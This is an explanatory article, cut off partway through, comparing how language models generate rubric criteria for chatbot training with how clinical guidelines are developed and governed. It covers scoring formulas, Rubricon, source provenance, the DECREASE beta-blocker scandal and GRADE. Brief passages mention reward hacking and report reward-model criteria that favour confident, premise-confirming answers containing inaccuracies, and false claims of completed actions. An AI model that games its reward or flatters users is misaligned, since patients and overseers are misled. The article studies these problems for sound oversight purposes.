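# Governance of machine-generated evaluation criteria compared with clinical guideline development

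## How machines write evaluation criteria and how medicine writes guidelines

An evaluation criterion is a written statement that an answer either meets or fails, such as "advises emergency care for chest pain". Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use lists of these criteria in training. A model scores the chatbot's answers against the list, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its later answers score higher. Specialists can write the lists by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have another model write them.

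Medicine has a longer record with documents of this kind. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care, based on a review of the evidence and a panel's judgement of benefits and harms. A single recommendation can change how thousands of doctors treat a condition, even if it is poorly founded. Medical organisations have therefore developed rules about who may write recommendations, what evidence they need, who checks them and when they expire.

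### A rubric and its score

A rubric is the weighted list of criteria for scoring answers to one prompt or one kind of task. Suppose a man of 58 tells a chatbot that he has had a pressing pain in his chest for half an hour, that it runs into his left arm, and that he wonders whether to take an antacid. A rubric for his question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | +5 |
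| States that the symptoms may mean a heart attack | +3 |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +3 |
| Explains that fast treatment limits damage to the heart | +1 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether an antacid helps | −4 |

The weight is the number of points a criterion adds to the score or takes from it. A model called the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In the judge's instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026), "met" means that the described behaviour is present, whether good or bad, so an answer that meets the negative criterion about antacids loses four points.

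Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, turn these verdicts into a reward, the number that training pushes upward, with the following formula:

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $c_k$, and $v$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0. In the chest pain rubric, the denominator is 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 12. An answer that tells the man to call the emergency services, names the possible heart attack and explains the urgency, but omits driving, earns 9 points and scores 0.75. An answer that covers everything except the emergency call, and suggests trying an antacid first, earns 3 + 3 + 1 − 4 = 3 points and scores 0.25.

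Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a Huawei paper by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses a version in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, a group might contain the good and muddled answers above, plus a perfect answer (1.00) and a refusal that meets no criterion (0). The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.40, which gives the perfect answer +1.26, the good one +0.63, the muddled one −0.63 and the refusal −1.26. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make the wording of the first two more likely and the wording of the last two less likely. Over many prompts and rounds, this also changes how the model answers questions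 that were not in the training set.

A criterion that all four answers meet, or that all four fail, cancels out of this comparison, so the model learns only from criteria on which the answers differ. A single one of these can change which answers training encourages. Without the antacid line, the muddled answer rises to 7/12, which is the new group average, so training stops discouraging it. If the line stays but the judge wrongly credits the muddled answer with the emergency call, perhaps because it mentions an ambulance, its score becomes 0.67. That is above the average, so training now encourages advice that could kill someone.

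This is why Yu and colleagues distinguish scoring errors in testing from scoring errors in training. When the set of answers is fixed, an error only adds noise, but during training a systematic error becomes an incentive. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) also warns that the training loop amplifies small biases. A weighted sum also lets minor merits make up for a grave omission. The Huawei system deals with this by setting the reward to zero when an answer fails any criterion that the rubric marks as essential.

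None of this needs a large budget. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. The judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined.

### How a model writes the criteria

Writing the criteria is the expensive part. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical dialogues for testing chatbots. They regard the cost of such work as the main limit on expert rubrics and the direct reason for automating them.

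The simplest automated method is to ask a model, called the generator, to write the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt for generating 7 to 20 items per question, depending on the question's complexity. Essential items get a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and "pitfalls", meaning common mistakes or omissions, −1 or −2. One sample item, for a question about stones in the ureter, gives credit for identifying a CT scan without contrast dye as the most sensitive test. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, but no field for a source.

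Chen and colleagues sort the more elaborate methods into five families by what the generator works from. The first derives criteria from the task description or from source text. For example, *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts from raw documents of the sort that models train on, and has a model turn each into a question, an answer and a weighted rubric. The second compares good answers with bad ones and extracts whatever separates them. The third takes standards from existing knowledge, such as academic survey articles or court judgments, and is the closest to medicine's approach. The fourth produces criteria at the moment of scoring, and the fifth trains a dedicated generator to tailor them to each query. In some systems, including one in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained writes criteria for its own training. Chen and colleagues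 also describe projects in which a model drafts a rubric and experts correct it once, and one in which a physician-led panel keeps revising the criteria as clinical understanding changes.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, was a precursor to these systems. A model criticised and compared answers using a short list of general principles. The list was the same for every prompt, whereas most newer systems write new criteria for each one.

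A model that is simply asked to write evaluation criteria tends to produce shallow ones that every decent answer meets, and sometimes ones that favour the worse answer. Rubricon, a pipeline that Tkachenko and colleagues at the company Handshake AI published in October 2026, is meant to correct these known faults by testing draft criteria on real answers, which makes it a good example to follow in detail.

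The system first collects five answers to the prompt from a strong model and three from a weak one, which in the experiments were GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The generator, also GPT-5.1, receives the prompt and the strong answers and drafts five separate rubrics. The judge, GPT-5 mini, then checks all eight answers against every draft criterion three times. From the results, the system computes what the paper calls each criterion's strong–weak edge, the share of strong answers that pass minus the share of weak answers that pass. If all five strong answers tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance and only one of the three weak ones does, the edge is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The system selects the draft with the highest average edge.

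Next comes a stage that adds criteria, in four steps:

1. The system looks through the four losing drafts for useful criteria that the winner lacks.
2. It breaks the prompt into separate requirements and writes criteria for any that the rubric does not yet cover.
3. It has the model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric may overlook. A separate model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists the defects, and those become new criteria.
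4. It has the model write an answer that satisfies the whole rubric, and a reviewer model looks for what such an answer still leaves out.

In the last stage, pruning, the system deletes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10, meaning that weak answers pass it noticeably more often than strong ones, or if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it. The system can then repeat the adding and pruning stages on the revised rubric.

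Tkachenko and colleagues tested whether the generated rubric resembles expert work by ranking eight new answers per task, each from a different model, with that rubric and again with one written by experts. The tasks came from four collections covering finance, consulting, physics, law, consumer questions and health. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A single draft had an average correlation of 0.359. Choosing the best of five drafts barely helped (0.364), and the first two steps that add criteria did not help on average. Using deliberately bad answers brought the largest gain, to 0.388. The average was 0.408 after the search for omissions and the first pruning, and 0.428 after a second round. The best competing method, from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, reached 0.393.

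The paper's headline figure of 9% greater alignment is the ratio of those last two numbers, so it measures improvement over a rival method and is little guide to closeness to experts. A correlation of 0.43 means, very roughly, that the two rubrics put two out of three pairs of answers in the same order, compared with one in two by chance. Some of the shortfall surely comes from the experts, since two physicians' separate rubrics for the same question would not rank every answer alike either. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped one set of chemistry tasks because they found the expert criteria vague and inconsistent. However, the generator had help from experts in two of the four collections, with example answers for the health tasks and worked reasoning for the finance and law tasks. In a separate test where people chose between two answers, Rubricon agreed with their choice 59.8% of the time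 and a general-purpose coding agent 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's criteria and once with the rival's. They then scored both resulting models on 500 other prompts using the physicians' own criteria. Training on Rubricon's criteria raised the model's score by 20.5% over its starting point and put it 4.5% ahead of the model trained on the rival's. This suggests that criteria written by one model can move another toward what physicians reward, at least on this test. Neither run trained on the physicians' criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance is lost by doing without them. The researchers call the generated rubrics far from perfect and recommend that human experts always review them.

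### What laboratories report

Published accounts of large commercial models confirm that rubrics shape training but are much less clear about who writes them. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the more detailed. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model compares its own answers in pairs and ranks them against three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the values the company wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answer), and a third set covers particular kinds of instruction. The report credits the company's data team with the third set but names no author, human or machine, when it introduces the other two. Rubrics are also used earlier, when an automated pipeline generates practice tasks that require software tools and pairs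 each task with a rubric. Only the attempts that a judge model finds successful become training data.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also find rubric-like criteria in the reports on GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. They say that DeepSeek uses rubrics to guide reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, and that the GLM-5 team scores chat and role-play on qualities such as creativity and consistency over long dialogues. They add that such practices are "often only partially documented". *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point, citing reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Research papers from companies can be more explicit. Yu and colleagues state that in the Huawei system, several leading models independently propose criteria and a second stage merges the proposals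 into the final checklist. Outsiders cannot tell how common machine-written criteria are in commercial training, whereas in medicine a guideline without named authors would persuade few doctors.

### From clinical question to guideline

A guideline begins with a question narrow enough to answer with evidence. The question specifies a group of patients, a treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization asked whether patients with severe or critical illness should receive baricitinib, a drug that dampens the immune response, in addition to standard care. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, emphasize the choice of outcomes. Patients care about dying, having a stroke or struggling for breath, but trials often measure things like blood oxygen because they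 are quicker and cheaper to measure. A treatment can improve blood oxygen without helping anyone live longer or feel better.

The next step is a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature by a stated method, apply explicit rules about which studies to include, and combine the results. For baricitinib, the review found four randomised trials with 10,815 patients. About 110 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 130 without it, a difference of 20, with a plausible range from 8 to 30. The summary that Lima and colleagues reproduce gives such figures for each outcome, so a doctor who disagrees with the panel can still see the evidence it used.

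A panel of clinicians, specialists in research methods and people who have lived with the condition then weighs the evidence. The panel usually forms before the review starts, because its members help to frame the question. They must also judge matters that trials do not settle, such as how much inconvenience or risk patients would accept for a given benefit. The panel rates both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of its recommendation. A strong recommendation indicates that almost all well-informed patients would choose the treatment, while a weak one indicates that a sizeable minority might decline it. For the same group of COVID-19 patients, the World Health Organization made a strong recommendation for corticosteroids.

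Outside reviewers read the draft before publication, and the developers are supposed to keep watching the literature afterward, but they don't always update their advice in time. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology declined to recommend a class of diabetes drugs for one common form of heart failure. Trials showing a benefit came out shortly after the panel's cut-off date, but Lima and colleagues found the old advice still in force in February 2023.

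### The eight standards of 2011

Much of this procedure became an explicit norm in the United States only in 2011, when a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, set standards for it in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. The report explains why they were needed. The number of randomised trials in the main medical database had grown from 5,000 a year around 1980 to 25,000 a year by the late 1990s, more than any doctor could follow. Guidelines had multiplied in response, and an international database listed more than 3,700 from 39 countries. Specialty societies, patient groups, government agencies, insurers and commercial companies all produced them, and some contradicted each other. Many developers did not explain how they had rated the evidence, left relevant groups off their panels or failed to manage their members' conflicts of interest.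 The committee judged that guideline quality had been unsatisfactory for decades. Congress had requested the study in a 2008 Medicare law so that organisations writing guidelines would know which methods were objective, scientifically valid and consistent.

The committee's eight standards run from the first meeting to the revision of the finished text:

1. Transparency. Developers publish in detail how they produced the guideline and who paid for it.
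2. Conflict of interest. Candidates for the panel declare their interests in writing before selection. Members give up investments that the recommendations could affect. Wherever possible members have no conflicts, and those who do remain a minority. The chair has none, and funders play no part in the work.
3. Composition of the panel. It includes methodologists, clinicians and people whom the guideline will affect, among them a current or former patient and a patients' advocate or organisation.
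4. Systematic review. The panel relies on reviews that meet a companion set of standards, and where reviewers work specifically for the guideline, the two groups discuss scope and results.
5. Evidence and strength. Each recommendation comes with its likely benefits and harms, a summary of the evidence and its gaps, an account of the part that values and opinion played, ratings of certainty and strength, and an explanation of any disagreement.
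6. Wording. A recommendation specifies exactly what to do and in which circumstances. Strong ones take a form that lets others check compliance.
7. External review. Scientists, clinicians, organisations, agencies, patients and members of the public can comment on a draft. The panel considers every comment and records in writing why it did or did not change the text.
8. Updating. The guideline shows its publication date, the date of its evidence review and the planned date of the next one. Developers monitor new research and revise when it affects an important recommendation.

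The committee wanted developers to meet all eight standards, although it accepted that some would need time. It asked the government to set up a way to certify developers whose procedures complied. It also anticipated the objection that good evidence is often missing. A review that finds no good trials still meets the fourth standard, provided the panel then states under the fifth that it relied on opinion or clinical experience instead.

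Checking compliance with the eight standards proved harder than writing them. Ghadimi, Guyatt and Brignardello‐Petersen (2024), in *Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment*, examined a scoring tool that translates the standards into 15 items. Several items tested whether developers had reported a step, but not whether they had done it well. A guideline could earn credit for describing its literature search even if the description showed a single database, poor search terms and an old cut-off date. The researchers rewrote the items to assess the quality of the search. Checks on machine-written criteria should also assess quality, because software can fill in every field of a form with almost no effort.

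### Which steps have a counterpart

Rubricon comes closest to these standards in how it words criteria. Its style guide requires each criterion to test one thing, state a clear condition for passing and make sense alone, and the sixth standard requires much the same of a strong recommendation. Its three importance labels, with weights of 5, 3 and 1, look like ratings of strength, but they are not backed by any rating of certainty. The five drafts are a weak substitute for a panel because one model writes them all from the same material. The reviewer models search answers for defects and omissions, and human reviewers who could reject a criterion appear only in the advice at the end of the paper. Repeated rounds of adding and pruning criteria revise the rubric in response to how models behave, not to new clinical trials.

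The two processes differ most in the evidence they use. A guideline panel asks whether patients who receive a treatment do better than patients who don't. The strong–weak edge measures whether a stronger model's answers show some feature more often than a weaker model's. This is a sensible way to filter out nonsensical criteria, and the stronger model will usually be right. But if the stronger model's answers include an outdated claim about a drug and the weaker model's never do, a criterion that rewards the claim will have a large edge, and the pruning rule may remove a correct criterion that penalises it.

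Under the reward formula, a criterion with no known source, no reviewer and no expiry date affects the trained model exactly as much as one of equal weight that has all three. Which steps of guideline development have a real counterpart when a model writes the criteria, and which of the missing steps should developers add before using those criteria in training?

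## Provenance: where a criterion comes from

Before anyone can grade, review or withdraw a criterion, they need to know where it came from. Provenance is the recorded chain from a criterion back to the sources, people, models and prompts that produced it. For a machine-written medical criterion, a full record would hold:

- the source passage, word for word, with the document's title, publisher, version and date
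- the trials or reviews on which that passage rests
- the patients and circumstances to which the passage applies
- the generator, its version and the date on which it wrote the criterion
- the prompt, with any documents or sample answers that it contained
- every later change, whether a person or a program made it, and the reason

A citation covers only part of the first item. One criterion in the chest pain rubric gives credit for telling the man not to drive himself to hospital. A generator could cite a respected heart attack guideline for this criterion even if the guideline never mentions driving, or mentions it only for patients going home after treatment.

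Provenance is also separate from correctness. Not driving is good advice whoever thought of it, and a perfectly documented criterion is wrong if its source is wrong. Once someone discovers the error, the record shows which criteria depend on that source.

The generator also cannot supply a missing record later. If a developer asks why the driving criterion matters, the generator will probably give a good reason, such as the risk of losing consciousness at the wheel. But it has no memory of the earlier run, and the criterion may have come from a sample answer in the prompt. The explanation can help a reviewer judge the criterion, but not trace its origin.

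### The beta-blocker recommendation

Between 2011 and 2014, European cardiologists found it hard to withdraw advice after its source had failed. Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, so it seemed plausible that starting them before an operation would prevent heart attacks. In 1999 a Dutch team under Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a trial that appeared to confirm this. The team had stopped it early because the drug seemed to save so many lives. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how, in response, a US federal agency listed the treatment among its clear opportunities for improving safety, and other American bodies made it a quality measure, a rule that scores clinicians or hospitals on whether they took a specified action. A later trial in the series, DECREASE IV, reported a survival benefit for patients at intermediate risk.

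In 2009 the European Society of Cardiology gave its highest grade of recommendation, class I, to beta blockers for patients who had coronary heart disease or an abnormal stress test and were about to have high-risk surgery. Cole and Francis (2014), in *Perioperative β blockade*, trace the recommendation mainly to two of the DECREASE trials. Poldermans had also chaired the society's guideline on the subject, as CardioExchange (2012) reported.

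In November 2011 a committee at Erasmus, the university where Poldermans worked, reported sloppy data collection in two of the DECREASE studies and fabricated data in one, according to MDedge's *Shattered trust mars Don Poldermans research*. Poldermans accepted the committee's conclusions but said he had not acted intentionally. A final report in October 2012 advised notifying the journals about DECREASE IV, V and VI, because the committee could not guarantee the findings were reliable. At that point no journal seemed to have retracted any of his studies, according to Retraction Watch's *Final report on cardiology researcher Poldermans confirms claims of misconduct* (2012).

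The paper reporting the DECREASE I trial received an expression of concern in July 2014. Retraction Watch's *"Wide differences in the memories" prompt expression of concern for Poldermans paper* (2014) quotes the investigating committee's findings that most of the written documentation was missing and that the people involved had different memories of how they had determined the patients' outcomes. The published paper credited the safety committee with the decision to stop the trial early, but three members of the steering committee's executive board had made it. The investigators could neither confirm nor dispel the doubts about the trial.

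Meanwhile, Cole, Francis and colleagues had statistically pooled the results of several trials in a meta-analysis that left out the DECREASE series. In the nine remaining trials, 162 of 5,264 patients who started a beta-blocker died, compared with 129 of 5,265 who received a placebo. The pooled estimate, published in 2013, was that beta-blockers increased the risk of death by 27%, with a plausible range from 1% to 60%. The two DECREASE trials had pointed to a reduction of more than half. Beta-blockers do prevent some heart attacks, which made the treatment look better than it was. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* estimates that they prevent one heart attack for every 72 patients treated and cause one death for every 214.

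The 27% figure is uncertain because its range barely excludes no effect and a single large trial, POISE, supplies most of the data. But *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a systematic review, found that DECREASE and the other trials still differed about as much on deaths from heart disease when POISE was excluded.

*Analyzing DECREASE trials to estimate evidence of data manipulation* (2017) reproduced the 27% estimate and calculated that, if all the trials measured the same effect, two results as extreme as those of the Dutch trials DECREASE I and IV would occur together about twice in ten million attempts. The researchers acknowledge that differences in drug, dose and timing could explain part of the gap. Their estimate of how many patients' results were manipulated ranged from 3 to all 1,066 in DECREASE IV, and from none to all 112 in DECREASE I. Provenance had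 failed in the trial data, before anyone wrote a guideline. Identifying invented data requires the original patient files, because published totals can show only that a trial is an outlier.

The European recommendation stayed at class I until 31 July 2014, more than two and a half years after the first findings from Erasmus. The society then downgraded it and excluded the discredited papers, as The BMJ reported. Cole and Francis had set out some of their concerns in the *European Heart Journal*, but the article disappeared from the journal's website within hours.

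In their own account of the affair, they mistakenly write that the meta-analysis covered 11 credible trials. It covered nine, and 11 is the total with the two DECREASE trials included. A generator that took the number from their article could cite it accurately and still be wrong, so a record should hold the original passage.

### How retracted trials reach guidelines

Beta-blockers are far from the only case. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe a project called VITALITY, in which they searched for systematic reviews that had pooled data from any of 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They then repeated the reviews' calculations with and without the retracted data.

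Nearly a quarter of the trials (312) appeared in at least one review. They affected 847 reviews containing 4,095 meta-analyses, of which the team could reproduce 3,902. Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the result in 8.4% of these, for example from apparent benefit to apparent harm, and changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0%. The effect was largest in small meta-analyses, where each trial has more influence on the result.

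The researchers then looked for guidelines that had used the worst-affected reviews and found 157 guideline documents that drew on 68 of them. One of these reviews compared the side effects of drugs for nausea after surgery. All eight of its trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness were later retracted, which left no evidence on the question. A 2014 guideline that used the review called the safety of such drugs well established and cited valid meta-analyses.

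The figure of 157 counts documents that relied on a distorted review, but some of their recommendations would still hold if the review were corrected. In another of the paper's examples, the guideline had not used the affected result. Xu and colleagues may also have missed affected guidelines, because they searched only for guidelines in English and did not follow trials that guidelines cite directly. They counted only formal retractions, which leaves out doubtful trials that journals have not retracted.

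DECREASE I and IV were still in that position in November 2017. Knight Science Journalism's *Forbes blames N E Journal for failure to retract Dutch cardiology studies* reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* considered two of Poldermans's papers and decided not to retract them or issue an expression of concern. The journal instead added an editor's note referring readers to the Dutch investigation.

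The timing of retractions in VITALITY matters for anyone designing a record. Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a check before publication would have caught the problem. In the other 523, the retraction came after publication, so those reviews needed a lasting link to their trials and somebody to act on any retraction. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

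### Tracing one criterion

Suppose today's generators had existed in 2010. A developer gives one of them the European guideline and asks for rubrics about preparing patients for surgery. The generator produces the criterion "recommends starting a beta-blocker before surgery", with a weight of 5, and training starts pushing a chatbot toward that advice.

The criterion is already worse than its source because it applies to everyone, whereas the cardiologists limited their advice to certain heart patients facing high-risk operations. A chatbot could earn five points for suggesting the drug to a healthy 30-year-old before a hernia repair. If the record included the source passage and the population it covers, a reviewer could spot this on the first day.

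Removing the criterion once the trials have lost their credibility is harder. The same passage may have produced dozens of differently worded criteria across many rubrics. One might reward "mentions bisoprolol", the drug in the DECREASE trials. Another might deduct points for telling a patient to avoid new heart medicines in the weeks before an operation. A search for "beta-blocker" would miss both, and it would also return sound criteria about the long-term treatment of heart failure, where, as Cole and Francis stress, the drugs are known to be safe and effective. If every criterion links to its source passage, a single query finds all the criteria that came from the 2009 recommendation, and only those.

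When the developer would think of running that query depends on how far back the record goes, and on what kind of news sets off a search:

| What the record leads back to | News that sets off a search | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the criterion's own text | None | Only by luck |
| The guideline and its version | The European society changes its recommendation | 31 July 2014 |
| The trials, with alerts for retractions only | A journal retracts DECREASE I or IV | Still waiting in November 2017 |
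| The trials, with alerts for investigations and editors' notices | Erasmus publishes its first findings | November 2011 |

A developer who watched the trials but waited for a formal retraction would have kept the criterion longer than one who knew only the name of the guideline. With the best record in the table, a developer would have found the problem 32 months before the guideline changed. That record must include the list of trials behind the recommendation, which a generator cannot get from the recommendation alone. Guidelines that follow the 2011 standards publish a summary of their evidence, so for those the developer only has to copy the list.

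An alert does not determine what to do next. In November 2011 nobody knew whether DECREASE I was sound, and the investigators never found out. The sensible response would have been to suspend the criterion and review the evidence without the suspect trials. That review would not have justified simply reversing the criterion. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* found more deaths and strokes when treatment starts within a day of the operation, but too little reliable data on starting two or more days before. The developer should therefore delete the old criterion, but has no good evidence for a new one that penalises every early start. Deleting the criterion also does not by itself correct a chatbot that has already learned the advice.

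### What current systems record

Some generators now look up medical sources before they write criteria. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a patient's question into several web searches, restricted to a list of authoritative medical sites. One model merges the top five results into a block of evidence and resolves any conflicts between them. Other models break the block into separate facts, write criteria from those facts and the patient's question, and check the draft for gaps and unsupported claims. The resulting rubrics covered 50.2% of the points in physicians' criteria for the same conversations, compared with 40.8% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in one step without searching.

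The search probably improves the criteria, but the finished rubric does not record which web pages they came from. The paper defines each entry as a criterion, an axis such as accuracy or communication, and a weight, so the sources are lost when the model merges the pages. If one page repeated the 2009 advice on beta-blockers and another the 2014 revision, the model would use one of them, and a reviewer who saw only the rubric could not tell which. A developer could avoid this by giving each retrieved passage an identifier and requiring every later step to keep it.

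Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese test of medical chatbots, has a much fuller record of where its criteria come from. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,536 questions and 6,411 criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria and linked each one that states a medical claim to an exact passage in a particular version of a document. The passages come from a vetted collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar texts. Where relevant, the record also includes the target population, laboratory method, unit, threshold and region. It has separate fields for the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation.

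A model audits every criterion against the collection and classifies it as verified, insufficient evidence, or applicability mismatch. Physicians review each finding and make the decision. An applicability mismatch means that the source is genuine but concerns a different kind of patient or test, since Zhao and colleagues do not treat citing a guideline as proof that its advice fits the case. The audit should catch the beta-blocker criterion if it appeared in a rubric for a healthy patient. For a heart patient awaiting major surgery in 2010, however, the criterion would pass, because a current guideline from a major society belongs to the top tier of sources. The fields listed in the paper trace a criterion to the guideline but not to the trials behind it, as in the second row of the table above. The researchers say that their records can be used to find and recheck every criterion affected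 by a revised guideline, but they have not yet tried this across successive versions.

Their results also suggest that developers should not rely on a generator to name its sources unprompted. Ten models answered between 97.5% and 99.7% of the questions about guideline content correctly. When they had to interpret a real laboratory report, they earned on average 77% of the points for identifying the relevant findings but only 16.5% for matching those findings to evidence, which required stating the applicable rule and naming a source. The prompts had not asked for sources, so the low score partly reflects the models' default behavior, and a model may be able to name a rule's source when asked. Whether or not it can, the source will usually be missing from a criterion unless the prompt requires it or the software records the material the generator was given.

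Where nobody kept a record, it is possible to look for supporting passages afterwards. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, did this for HealthBench Professional, a test based on 525 conversations with medical professionals. Clinicians had established its 1,135 criteria. The two researchers set aside 150 that concerned matters such as formatting, and compared the remaining 985 with guidelines and other authoritative documents:

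| Result of the comparison | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage in the document supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document has nothing on the subject | 67 |
| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The document acknowledges a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus | 9 |

Kaul and Khurshid lower the supported share from 89% to 86% to allow for errors, because a language model did the matching and they checked its work by hand. Those three percentage points represent about 30 criteria, roughly as many as the 28 contradictions, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact count. The clinician is not necessarily at fault in each of the 28, since the guideline could be out of date or unsuited to the patient. Kaul and Khurshid also argue more broadly that guidelines are a poor stand-in for what happens to patients.

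Even so, the contradictions are the most useful result of the exercise, because they show a reviewer where to look first. They make up 2.8% of the clinical criteria. If a generator contradicted guidelines at the same rate as these clinicians, a set of 50,000 clinical criteria would contain about 1,400 that contradict a guideline. That is too many to find by reading at random but few enough for a team of specialists to examine.

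A matching passage does not prove that the clinician who wrote the criterion had it in mind. For some purposes this hardly matters. If the passage changes, any criterion that agrees with the old version should be reviewed, wherever it came from. But matching cannot uncover errors with a common origin. If one faulty prompt led a generator to drop the patient group from hundreds of criteria, as in the beta-blocker example, finding them all would require a record of the prompt.

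### Criteria without a document

Many criteria can't be traced to a passage in any guideline, such as those that say a chatbot should get to the point, match the user's tone or offer examples. They usually come from people's preferences, sometimes indirectly. For example, companies show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model then scores answers during the chatbot's training, but it outputs only a number, without reasons.

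*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2026) describes ARGO, a method for turning a reward model's scores back into written criteria. ARGO uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to write rubrics that reproduce the reward model's preferences. A judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the generator earns a higher reward the more closely the judge's preferences match those of the reward model.

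The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The criteria from the first model put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy. They described usable content, such as code or lists, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and confirmed it confidently. The criteria from the expert-trained model stressed accuracy and exact compliance with instructions, and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. A chatbot trained on the first set could learn to give patients confident answers that contain mistakes, although no criterion in that set concerns medicine.

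This comparison does not isolate the effect of who was choosing, because the two groups also saw different prompts and answers. Sodhi and colleagues say that the contrast reflects both the people and the material. A useful record would therefore have to describe the people, the material they saw and the question they answered. The same paper gives an example of why the question matters. A reward model for web pages scored a page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one. Its training data came from people who had compared pages for their looks, which explains why the resulting criteria give little weight to whether a page works.

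The record must also identify the version of the generator, because different versions can produce different rubrics from the same preferences. During training on the experts' data, early rubrics contained many overrides and caps on the score, while later ones dropped most of them and predicted the reward model's preferences better. It would also help to state how well the criteria fit the preferences. For the ordinary users, ARGO's rubrics were about 76% accurate on new pairs when they learned from the reward model, and about 64% when they learned directly from people's choices. The researchers think that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. Even the better rubrics get about one pair in four wrong, so they describe the preferences only approximately and may leave out something important.

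In medicine, the 2011 standards require panels to explain what part values and opinion played in a recommendation, so a reader can see whose judgement it was and disagree with it. The equivalent record for a criterion that came from preferences consists of a description of the group that gave them, a sample of the comparisons and the rate of agreement. For a criterion that Rubricon derived from a deliberately bad answer, the record consists of that answer and the reviewer model's list of defects.

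The remaining criteria are those a generator writes from a bare prompt, using what it learned in training. Nobody can trace their origin with any confidence, so the source field should read "none". Developers could accept that for a criterion about tone or layout, but reject any medical claim until somebody finds a passage that supports it. Med Evidence Bench makes the same distinction, requiring sources only for criteria that state a medical claim. The rule is practical, but it would allow the preference for concrete answers with minor inaccuracies, which makes no medical claim but could still affect every medical answer the chatbot gives.

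## How sure the evidence is and how much a criterion should count

A source record shows which trials a criterion is based on, but not how trustworthy they are or how many points the criterion should be worth. Most rubrics use one number, the weight, for both. Guideline panels judge the two separately, many of them using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Lima and colleagues report that more than 110 guideline organisations endorse it. In 2025, a group led by Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, published a simplified version called Core GRADE in seven papers in The BMJ.

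### Rating the evidence

Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true one. GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. A panel rates certainty separately for each outcome, because the same trials may measure deaths reliably but quality of life badly.

The starting level depends on the type of study. As Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*, randomised trials start at high. Studies that only observe patients start at low, because people who get a treatment often differ from those who don't, and statistical adjustment can't remove every difference. The panel then looks for five problems, each of which can lower the rating by a level or more:

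1. Risk of bias. The researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result, for instance by letting doctors know who was getting the drug.
2. Inconsistency. The studies disagree, as the DECREASE trials and the other beta-blocker trials did about deaths.
3. Indirectness. The studies cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the panel's question, for instance blood oxygen instead of survival.
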